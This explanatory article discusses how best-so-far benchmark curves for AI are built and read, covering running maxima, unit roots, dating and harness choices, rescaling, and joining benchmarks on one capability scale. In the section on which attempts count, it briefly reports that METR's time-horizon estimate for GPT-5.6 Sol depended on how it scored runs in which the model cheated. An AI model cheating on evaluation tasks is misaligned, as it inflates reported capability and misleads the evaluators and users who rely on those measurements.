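# Best-so-far benchmark curves as a measure of AI progress

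## What a best-so-far curve is and the statistics needed to read it

A best-so-far curve is a graph of the highest score any AI system has reached on a test by each date. It rises when a system beats the previous record and otherwise stays level. Researchers also call it a state-of-the-art (SOTA) curve. They use it to describe past progress in AI and to estimate future progress, often by fitting a straight line to it.

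A best-so-far curve is easy to draw from a list of results but harder to read. The highest of many scores behaves differently from the individual scores, and standard methods for analyzing trends make assumptions that the curve may not meet. The terms used to discuss these problems come partly from machine learning and partly from the statistics of time series (measurements in order of date).

### Ten scores and their running maximum

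A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score is the mark a system gets, very often the percentage of tasks it solves. Every percentage benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score a system can get in practice, which can be below 100%. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the best conceivable model may never get full marks if some examples have wrong labels.

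An attempt is one scored result on the benchmark, good or bad. Strictly speaking it belongs to a model together with its harness, meaning the software, tools and settings through which someone runs the model on the tasks. The same model in a better harness makes a second attempt, and may well score higher. A record is an attempt that beats every earlier one. (A tie doesn't count, and the first attempt is a record by convention, since it has nothing to beat.)

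The running maximum is the operation that turns attempts into a curve. After each attempt, keep the larger of the previous value and the newest score. If X(t) is the score of attempt t and M(t) is the best so far, then M(t) = max(M(t−1), X(t)). Here are ten invented scores, in percent and in order of date:

| Attempt | Score | Best so far | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | yes |
| 2 | 38 | 41 | |
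| 3 | 46 | 46 | yes |
| 4 | 44 | 46 | |
| 5 | 45 | 46 | |
| 6 | 58 | 58 | yes |
| 7 | 49 | 58 | |
| 8 | 52 | 58 | |
| 9 | 55 | 58 | |
| 10 | 61 | 61 | yes |

The scores fall three times. The best-so-far column never falls, and can't. Only four of the ten attempts leave any mark on it.

In the score column, attempt 6 is well above its neighbours, and the scores then rise steadily from 49 to 55 over attempts 7 to 9. In the best-so-far column, attempts 6 to 9 appear as a 12-point jump followed by no change. A reader who saw only the best-so-far column might infer a breakthrough and then a stall, but seeing both columns would more likely suggest steady improvement with one unusually high score.

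A level stretch on a real curve is just as ambiguous. Ott and colleagues list several possible causes: the technology may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores may already have reached the ceiling (which they call saturation). Only the first would reflect a limit on what AI can do.

### Who publishes such curves

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers with Code, formerly the largest central repository of benchmark results. They plotted all of each benchmark's results as dots and drew a line through the best ones. When they sorted 1,079 of these curves by shape, 460 looked most like continuous growth, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a burst. The Stanford AI Index, an annual report, tracks selected benchmarks for each type of task and compares the results with human performance. Ott and colleagues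 recount that its 2021 edition found gains in computer vision flattening, while language models were improving faster than the tests available for them.

Two newer measures now get much of the attention, partly because tests become less useful over time. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It gives each model a single score, estimated from 41 benchmarks that Epoch places on one scale by comparing models tested on several of them. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum.

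Epoch AI has published a best-so-far curve of the ECI, with data as of 1 September 2026, that shows every model alongside the ones that were the best on release. The curve starts in March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4, at 126.19. No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51. That set a record by a third of a point, although the 90% confidence interval around each of the two scores is more than six points wide. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 in June 2026, and the twenty or so models released over the next two months all scored lower. One of them, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.59, which would have been a record at any date before 23 April, but it doesn't affect the curve because Claude Fable 5 had already scored higher.

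The second measure is the 50% time horizon, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the nonprofit evaluator updates as it tests new systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model itself works.

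METR's chart resembles a best-so-far curve but isn't strictly one. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks, it covered 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some models because they were far from the frontier on release and so unlikely to change the trend. METR also warns readers against treating its measurements as a complete record of the most capable models. The tasks have changed too. METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

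Readers use these charts to judge how fast AI is improving, which Epoch estimates with two slopes. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The best score among models without that training rose by about 6 points a year.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a benchmark trend is part of the case that AI has sped up Anthropic's own research. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers presumably have to rely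 on the trend more than METR did.

The measured speed of progress also depends on the units. Epoch AI intends the ECI to be linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it says that a slope in ECI points is meaningful only when compared with other slopes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a tenfold gain in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

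### Stationary series, trends and unit roots

Suppose a laboratory retests one unchanged model on the same benchmark every month and gets 51, 49, 50, 52, 48, 50, 49, 51. The scores vary around 50 with no trend. Statisticians call a series stationary when its statistical behaviour (its mean, its spread, and the way each value depends on earlier ones) stays the same over time, so that any long stretch looks much like any other.

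The scores of successive AI systems are not stationary, because their average rises. A series can rise in more than one way, and the difference is easy to miss on a graph. The two right-hand columns below both start at 50, gain 2 points in a normal period, and have the same surprises. The largest surprise by far is a gain of 6 in period 4.

| Period | Surprise | Fixed trend | Trend-stationary series | Random walk with drift |
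|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | +1 | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| 3 | −1 | 54 | 53 | 54 |
| 4 | +6 | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| 5 | 0 | 58 | 58 | 64 |
| 6 | −1 | 60 | 59 | 65 |
| 7 | +1 | 62 | 63 | 68 |
| 8 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 70 |

A trend-stationary series is a fixed trend plus the current surprise. Once the surprise passes, the series returns to the trend. It is called trend-stationary because its fluctuations around the trend are stationary.

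The random walk with drift does not return to a trend line. Each value is the previous value plus a drift of 2 points plus a new surprise, so every surprise stays in the total permanently. The drift is the average change per period. Both series are at 62 in period 4, but by period 8 they are 6 points apart, because the 6-point surprise remains in the random walk and has disappeared from the other series.

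A random walk is the simplest series with a unit root. To see what the term means, suppose a series carries a fixed share of each surprise over from one period to the next. With a share of one half, a surprise of 6 shrinks to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. With a share of nine tenths it shrinks to 5.4, 4.9 and 4.4, and about 2 points of it are left after ten periods. With a share of exactly one it remains 6, 6, 6 for as long as the series runs, and the series has a unit root. (The name comes from algebra: the number one is a solution, or root, of the equation that describes how the series depends on its own past.)

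In the random walk above, the changes from one period to the next are 3, 1, 8, 2, 1, 3 and 2. Each is the drift plus that period's surprise, so if the surprises are stationary, the changes are too, even though the level is not. This is why statisticians often analyse such a series through its changes.

Non-stationary is therefore a broader term than unit root. Any series with a rising average is non-stationary, including a trend-stationary one, but only some of these series have a unit root.

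The distinction matters most when forecasting just after a surprise. For example, a forecaster in period 4, with the latest score at 62, might want to predict the score in period 8. The right forecast is 64 if the series is trend-stationary, because most of the recent jump will soon disappear, and 70 if it is a random walk.

The two kinds also differ in how large forecast errors can get. If the surprises are typically 2 points in size, a trend-stationary series will typically lie about 2 points from its trend, whether next year or in a century. A random walk moves further from its expected path as time passes, typically 4 points after four periods and 20 points after a hundred. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, can also produce an excellent-looking fit between two unrelated unit-root series.

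Economists have argued for decades over whether a recession permanently lowers national output or whether output returns to its old path. The same question arises when an AI system scores unexpectedly high on a benchmark, and the answer plausibly depends on where the extra points came from. If a laboratory finds a better way to train models and its rivals copy it, later systems start from the higher level and the gain is permanent. If the points came from a lucky run, or from tuning a model to the quirks of one benchmark, there is no reason to expect the next system to keep them.

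A short series seldom has enough data to show whether the carry-over is 1 or slightly less. Epoch's curve for reasoning models has 13 records, and with so few points it is very hard to distinguish 0.9 from 1.

### What the running maximum adds

All of this applies to the raw results as they arrive. A best-so-far curve plots their running maximum, which behaves differently.

The best-so-far curve for the trend-stationary series in the table is 50, 53, 53, 62, 62, 62, 63, 64. The series itself was back on trend by period 5, but the curve stays at 62 until the trend catches up with it in period 7. The surprise still wears off, as it would not with a unit root, but the curve flattens instead of falling. While it is flat, progress appears to have stopped.

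An error in one score can also change the best-so-far values that follow it. Suppose the benchmark's answers had leaked into the model's training data before attempt 6 in the list of ten scores, and the model would have scored 48 without the leak. Correcting the error changes one number in the score column but four in the best-so-far column, from 58 each to 48, 49, 52 and 55. The number of records rises from four to seven, and both the apparent breakthrough at attempt 6 and the stall after it disappear.

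Because the curve plots the running maximum of the results, a jump followed by a plateau may come from the systems themselves or from taking the maximum. Readers can't tell which from the curve alone.

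## Building the curve from a list of results

Someone building a best-so-far curve has the score and date of every attempt, including those the finished graph leaves out. Before taking the running maximum, the builder has to decide which attempts to include, what date to give each one, and what to do when the benchmark changes. Some of these decisions hardly affect the result, but others can move a record by tens of percentage points.

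### Where the results come from

Meta shut down Papers with Code, the repository that Ott and colleagues used, in July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026). CodeSOTA wants to be the successor, so it has a reason to say the old leaderboards are gone, but Coursera gives the same month. Coursera adds that the old data are still public, so anyone can rebuild a curve up to mid-2025. CodeSOTA also reports that the site's address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. That page links to the papers' code but doesn't replace the tables of scores.

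Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, has been reviving the Papers with Code leaderboards at a new address. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, posted under the username nielz_r, he explained that AI agents read the papers and compile the tables, and he checks the results. He had so far included only papers he already knew to be state of the art. This selection suits a leaderboard but is a poor basis for studying a curve, because it leaves out the attempts that fell short of the state of the art.

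For language models, Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results is probably the most convenient replacement. Its *Use this data* page allows free reuse with credit and offers a software library with an example script for tracking the best model on a benchmark over time. Epoch ran some of the tests itself, with a consistent setup, and collected the rest from outside sources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the outside results, different models generally ran in different harnesses.

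Separate charts may also rest on the same few sources, and agreement between two trends means less if both rely on the same tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of the 71 measurements in the sample, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa picked the systems and doesn't claim that they represent the whole field.

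### Dating an attempt

An attempt can have three dates: when the developer released the model, when someone ran the test, and when the score became public. Epoch AI links each result to the model's release date, which is the natural choice for asking when a capability became available. Because evaluators also test older models, this choice can make a curve start before its benchmark existed, and earlier parts of the curve can always change. If someone tests a two-year-old model tomorrow and it does unexpectedly well, the curve rises at the point two years ago.

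The publication date is better for asking what people knew at the time, for instance when checking an old forecast. But it makes the curve depend on how soon models are tested as well as how fast AI improves. Suppose the model behind attempt 6 in the list of ten invented scores, which scored 58%, had not been tested until after attempt 9. The scores would then run 41, 38, 46, 44, 45, 49, 52, 55, 58, 61, with seven records instead of four. The jump and the plateau would disappear, even though the scores themselves are the same.

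Such delays are normal. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) puts the lag between a release and independent verification at weeks to months. Occasionally the measurement comes before the release. METR published its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but Epoch lists the model's release date as 9 July.

Even a release date can require judgment. Epoch AI lists a model named "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" with a release date of 25 January 2024. The choice between November and January doesn't affect the curve, because the model scored 125.98 on the ECI, a fifth of a point less than GPT-4. If it had scored slightly higher, the choice would have determined when the long plateau after GPT-4 ended.

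### Which attempts count

Amin notes that developers themselves publish most scores for the newest models. Independent testers don't always get the same results. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It suspects differences in settings, such as the wording of the prompt, but couldn't trace the cause because those who run benchmarks often don't publish their settings.

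A curve of self-reported scores is more complete and up to date, while a curve of verified scores is easier to defend. Amin analyses both kinds of list, a full panel of 34 models and a core of 23 that leaves out unverified entries and duplicate variants. Mixing self-reported and verified scores without marking them is risky because the running maximum keeps whichever is higher, which in the GPQA example would be the developer's 65%.

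Effort settings raise a similar problem because many models can think for longer at extra cost, and each setting gives a different score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings and providers, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A model's ECI can therefore combine results that no single setting achieved. The alternative index in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* treats each effort setting as a separate model.

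Epoch's rule works for measuring what a model can do at its best, but separate entries are better for anyone who cares about cost or wants to know whether a record came from a better model or from more thinking time. More thinking time can shift scores without any retraining. When Amin compared GPT-5.4 at standard and very high effort, its science score moved by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict.

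The harness can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with the standard harness that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses for every developer. It scored 99.9% with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model works from. The foundation published both results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* also reports the 62.7% and a near-perfect score with a custom adapter.

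The benchmark has reached its ceiling if the 99.9% counts, but more than a third of the range is left if only the 62.7% does. A curve for comparing developers should use the standard harness. A curve of the best result anyone has obtained has to include the 99.9%, but the jump will reflect both a better model and a better harness unless someone also tests earlier models with adapters built for them.

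A curve of the best AI system should include results from harnesses that call several models and combine their answers, but a curve of the best model should not. Ho and colleagues left out the many specialised harnesses for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. These systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks, and a capability estimate for a system tuned to one test would be unrepresentative.

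Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and only the lowest falls within the range it considered reliable on its older tasks, which was up to 16 hours. Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible rule for a user who needs the work done, but whichever rule the builder adopts has to apply to earlier models too.

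### When the test or the scores change

In June 2026 Epoch AI reissued FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in the first version. Epoch AI puts the first version's error rate at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest.

The cleanest remedy is to rerun every model on the corrected set, if the old models are still available. Otherwise, Epoch rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. Because 40% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, a model could score at most 60%, so an old score of 30% becomes 50%. This assumes that models got no credit on the faulty problems and that those problems were about as hard as the rest. If a model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the new score.

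Putting uncorrected old scores and new scores on one curve would be a mistake. A model that got 30% on the old set might get about 50% on the new one, and the correction would appear as progress in the running maximum.

Epoch makes a similar adjustment for guessing. Random answers get about 25% on a test with four options per question, so Epoch rescales the scores to make that level zero. The two GPQA Diamond scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65% and 55%, become 53% and 40%, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 13.

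Scores can also change even when the test and the model stay the same. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, so new results for one model can shift the others. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an earlier edition, in which OpenAI's o3-pro scores 148.75, two points ahead of o3. In the September 2026 edition, it scores 147.51, less than half a point ahead. Anyone building a curve should therefore take all scores from one edition, record its date, and recompute the running maximum from the full list at every update. Adding new records to the end of an old curve would keep scores that Epoch has since revised.

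### Small gains, scales and spacing

Several ECI records beat the previous record by much less than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, o3-pro beat o3 by 0.45, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77. The 90% interval around each of the three new scores is at least 3.5 points wide.

One could accept a record only if the new model's entire interval lies above the last accepted record. In Epoch's September edition, this rule cuts the 13 records for reasoning models to seven: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro. The height of the curve changes very little, since the stricter curve is never more than 2.4 points below the ordinary one and ends 0.8 points below it. Real gains that are too small to pass on their own still count once enough of them have accumulated.

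The rule is crude. GPT-5 passes automatically because Epoch gives its fixed score no interval. Two models' errors may also be related, since both depend on the same benchmarks. A better test would refit the index many times, as Epoch already does for its trend, and count how often the new model scores higher. Neither method removes the upward bias from picking the best of many noisy scores.

The builder then has to choose a vertical scale. Raw percentages are the easiest to read, but they make gains near 100% look small. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of tasks solved to tasks not solved, so 50% is zero and the scale stretches towards both ends. Log error is the logarithm of the share of tasks not solved, so every halving of the error rate covers the same distance on the scale.

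| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Fall in log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 | 1.65 | 1.61 |

All three scales keep the scores in the same order, so they give the same records on the same dates. The choice of scale changes how large each gain looks, and so whether a trend seems to bend. Log-odds suit a benchmark whose scores cover most of the range, and log error suits one where the remaining mistakes matter most. Both magnify small differences close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 6.9 in log-odds, whereas 99.5% would be 5.3, and a few wrong labels could account for the difference. Neither scale has a value at exactly 100%.

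Analysts who fit a line to the curve must also choose between using one point per record and one per calendar period. Epoch fits its ECI trends to the records only, so the plateau of almost a year after GPT-4 has just two points, one at each end. With monthly values it would have about a dozen, nearly all identical.

In Epoch's September edition, the choice between fitting a line to the records and fitting it to month-end values matters more for the slower trend. For models without reasoning training, the line through the ten records rises by 6.4 points a year, and the line through the month-end values rises by 5.7. For reasoning models, the slopes are 14.2 and 14.3 respectively. Monthly points reflect how long each record stood, but they can also make a short list of records look like a large sample, because most points repeat the previous month's value.

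The last flat stretch needs separate treatment because nobody knows yet how long it will last. Epoch's line for reasoning models uses data only up to the latest record on 9 June 2026, and its table marks later dates as beyond the fitted range. By 27 August the line had reached 165.0, while the best score was still 162.5. Leaving out the flat months makes progress look slightly faster. Ending the monthly fit in June instead of August raises its slope from 14.3 to 14.6 points a year.

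Extending the curve level to the date of the data is honest if the graph marks the extension as provisional. Independent test results arrive late, so a model released during that period may still turn out to have set a record. Epoch accessed its data on 1 September, but the newest model in it came out on 13 August, so the final weeks of a level line would reflect missing results rather than a failure to improve.

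### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To follow progress for longer, whoever builds the curve has to continue it on a harder test. Plotting the new scores after the old ones doesn't work, because scores on a harder test start lower and the running maximum would stay at the old record.

Ho and colleagues built a statistical model that puts different benchmarks on one scale. It is close to item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The model predicts the score of an AI model m on a benchmark b as

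score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the AI model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point.

This method can compare two systems that never took the same test. Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 0 and slope 1. System X scores 50% on A, so its capability is 0. System Y scores 88% on A, so its capability is 2. Y also scores 27% on the harder benchmark B. If B also has slope 1, Y's capability is one unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 3. System Z has taken only B and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above B's difficulty, so its capability is 4.

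The answer depends on B's slope. If the slope is 2, the same scores put B's difficulty at 2.5 and Z's capability at 3, which halves Z's lead over Y. Y's single score on B isn't enough to determine the slope. That requires at least two systems that have taken both tests, and many more if the scores are noisy.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time.

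The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The ECI uses the same basic model but sets its scale by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

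Epoch AI's *Methodology* now also estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Because the two anchor models have no uncertainty, the range for any other model describes its position relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

The same rise in percentage points can represent very different gains in capability, depending on a benchmark's slope. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the reasoning test, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points for its expected score to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a shallower slope, it needs to gain about 35.

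All of this assumes that a single number can describe a system's capability, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true. Anthropic's models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The predictions are still fairly good on average. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their statistical model accounts for 71% of the variation between systems.

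The estimates for the newest tests are less certain. Few models have done well on them yet, so most scores are on the flat bottom part of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those tests are. The estimates also depend on which tests are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, even if every system's answers stayed the same.

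A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* objected that the index leaves out models from before 2023 and so hasn't been shown to keep working when today's tests saturate. The commenter suggested extending the series backwards with older, saturated benchmarks. Epoch extended it to earlier models in two analyses, but not in its September 2026 curve.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the roughly straight ECI trend and the exponential growth in METR's time horizons are essentially the same trend plotted on different axes. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that each extra unit of capability goes with a time horizon about 40 times as long. The method can place systems on a common scale, but it can't show that equal distances on that scale are equal amounts of progress.

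### How well joins hold up

The simplest way to join an old test to a new one is to add a constant to every score on one of them, so that the two series agree where they overlap. This works only if a gain on the old test corresponds to an equal gain on the new one. Costa checked this for two joins by taking systems with scores on both tests and fitting a line to predict the new score from the old. A slope of 1 means that adding a constant is enough.

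In Ho and colleagues' model, if scores are in log-odds, the slope of Costa's line is the new benchmark's α divided by the old one's. A slope of 1 means the two benchmarks separate weak from strong systems equally sharply and differ only in difficulty.

| Join | Systems in common | Scale | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, version 1.0 to 1.1 | 7 | logarithm of the horizon | 1.206 | 1.021 to 1.390 |
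| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | log-odds | 0.976 | 0.793 to 1.159 |

Adding a constant doesn't seem to be enough for METR's two versions. With a slope of 1.206, a system whose horizon is ten times another's on the old version has a horizon about 16 times the other's on the new one. Shifting the new measurements to meet the old series would therefore make horizons appear to grow faster after the join simply because the test had changed. The slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 whichever system Costa leaves out, so no single system accounts for the result. Seven systems is still a small sample, but a larger comparison looks possible because METR re-estimated 14 models on the new version.

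MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with different questions and answer options and more reasoning. For the same six systems, the slope between the two benchmarks is close to 1 in log-odds, 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 with the logarithm of the score. Adding a constant might therefore be enough to join them in log-odds, but not on the other two scales. Costa treats this pair as a stress test because the two benchmarks don't measure quite the same thing.

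Neither comparison included enough systems to detect a modest mismatch. Costa calculates that the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The near-perfect slope for MMLU is therefore weak evidence that the join is sound. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 common systems for METR's versions and 23 for the MMLU pair. The method also treats the old scores as free of error, which usually makes a slope look shallower than it is.

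Costa argues that those common systems should cover a wide range of scores and come from different model families. Evaluators need to start running both tests before the leading models all score close to 100% on the old one, because after that, those models can no longer help to locate the new test on the old scale.

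## Why a running maximum is non-stationary, and when it has a unit root

Analysts often fit a trend directly to the running maximum. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, fits a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve to the running maximum of the scores on each benchmark, then picks the best of the three with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. This method assumes that progress follows a fixed path and that deviations from it die out. If the running maximum has a unit root, the deviations are permanent, and the shape of the best-fitting path may depend heavily on a few unexpected past scores.

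A running maximum is non-stationary as long as new records are possible, because it can rise but never fall. Whether it also has a unit root depends on the underlying attempts.

### The argument that every running maximum has a unit root

The rule M(t) = max(M(t−1), X(t)), where X(t) is the newest score, can also be written as a sum:

M(t) = M(t−1) + max(0, X(t) − M(t−1)).

Each new value of a running maximum is the full previous value plus a gain, which is zero unless the newest attempt sets a record. A random walk also adds each step to its full previous value.

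The strongest form of the argument is that a running maximum has a unit root by construction, whatever the attempts are like. Each value is the previous value, with a weight of exactly one, plus any improvement. Between records the curve repeats its last value, so the effect of a past surprise doesn't fade. And because the curve can't fall, later attempts can't reverse it.

Those observations are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because any series can be written as its previous value plus a change. For example, the series from the first section that carries over half of each surprise goes from 6 to 3 and then 1.5. That is the previous value, with a weight of one, plus changes of −3 and −1.5. In a random walk, the changes don't depend on the level. The gains of a running maximum do, because a record of 58 is harder to beat than a record of 46, and the next attempt will beat it by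 less if it beats it at all.

A surprise can also disappear without the curve falling, if later attempts catch up with it. For example, two running maxima might receive the same attempts, except that one starts 5 points higher because of a mistake. The gap narrows when an attempt beats the lower curve, and it closes for good at the first attempt that beats the higher one. Two random walks with the same surprises would stay 5 points apart forever.

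So the useful question is how long the two curves take to merge. The next three models give different answers.

### Attempts from a fixed distribution

Suppose first that AI isn't improving at all. Every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, as if many laboratories kept submitting equally good systems. Let F(x) be the probability that an attempt scores x or less. The curve is at or below x after t attempts only if every one of the t attempts is, so

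P(M(t) ≤ x) = F(x)^t.

This probability changes with t, which makes the curve non-stationary even though the attempts are stationary. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60, the average best score rises from 50 after one attempt to 58 after nine and 59.8 after 99, although the systems do not improve.

The chance that attempt t sets a record is 1/t. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains this result with sticks of different lengths in a random order: the longest of t sticks is equally likely to be in any position, so it comes last one time in t. The shape of F doesn't matter, provided there are no ties. (On a small benchmark with few possible scores, ties are common and records are rarer than this.)

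These chances add up to an expected 2.9 records after ten attempts, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. The ten invented scores in the first section had four records. When nothing is improving, the chance of four or more records in ten attempts is 29%, according to a formula in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017). The number of records alone would therefore be poor evidence of progress in that example.

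Real AI results fit this model poorly. Epoch AI's September edition of the ECI lists roughly 85 models released between GPT-4 and early September 2024, and five of them (counting GPT-4) set a record. If later models had been no better, the next 140 or so would have set about one more record, but they set 13.

Even without any improvement, though, a surprise in the curve isn't quite permanent. If the record is m, the expected value of the curve after one more attempt is

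m + ∫ (1 − F(x)) dx, with the integral running from m upwards.

The slope of this expression with respect to m is 1 − (1 − F(m)) = F(m), the probability that the next attempt falls short of the current record. If a small error raises the record, the curve keeps the whole error when the next attempt falls short and loses it when the next attempt beats the record, so on average a fraction F(m) of the error carries over.

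F(m) therefore plays the same role as the carry-over share in the first section, except that it changes with the level of the curve. If scores are spread evenly between 40 and 60, F(m) is 0.5 when the record is 50, 0.9 when the record is 58 and 0.99 when the record is 59.8. For any continuous distribution, its average after t attempts is t/(t+1). F(m) approaches one as the record rises, but reaches it only when the record is at the ceiling, where no better score is possible and the curve stops moving.

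The slow approach to one explains why such a curve can look as though it has a unit root. A second reason it fails the textbook definition is that its changes aren't stationary either. The chance of a change is 50% at the second attempt, 10% at the tenth and 1% at the hundredth. Analyzing changes instead of levels, the usual remedy for a unit root, would therefore still leave a non-stationary series.

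We can also write the rule as M(t) = a(t)·M(t−1) + (1 − a(t))·X(t), where a(t) is 1 if the attempt falls short and 0 if it sets a record. The running maximum then resembles a series that carries over a randomly varying share of its previous value each period. *Testing for strict stationarity in a random coefficient autoregressive model* (2019) notes that taking period-to-period changes doesn't guarantee stationarity for such series. The resemblance is only partial, because the chance that a(t) is 1 depends on how high the record already is.

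Plateaus in this model get longer without limit. A record that stands after t attempts has a 50% chance of still standing after 2t, because the best of 2t attempts is equally likely to be in the first half or the second. The average wait for the next record is infinite, as Wergen points out, because there is always some chance that the current record is extremely hard to beat.

### Attempts with a steady trend

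Now suppose that systems improve at a constant rate. Attempt t scores

X(t) = c·t + e(t),

where c is the drift per attempt and e(t) is independent noise. The mathematics is simplest if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like distribution with a longer tail on the upper side. With a scale of 1, the probability that the noise is y or less is exp(−e^(−y)), and its standard deviation is about 1.28. The scale sets the units. If one unit of noise is 2 percentage points on some benchmark, a drift of 0.1 means an improvement of 0.2 percentage points per attempt.

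The Gumbel distribution is convenient because the highest of several Gumbel scores also has a Gumbel distribution, with the same spread but shifted upward. For most other distributions, the spread changes too.

Let D(t) be the curve minus its trend, M(t) − c·t. Subtracting c·t from both sides of the rule for the running maximum gives

D(t) = max(D(t−1) − c, e(t)).

While a record stands, the trend rises towards it and D falls by c with each attempt. A new record lifts D again. If c = 0.1, D is at 3.0 and the next three noise values are 0.4, 1.2 and 3.1, then D goes to 2.9, 2.8 and 3.1.

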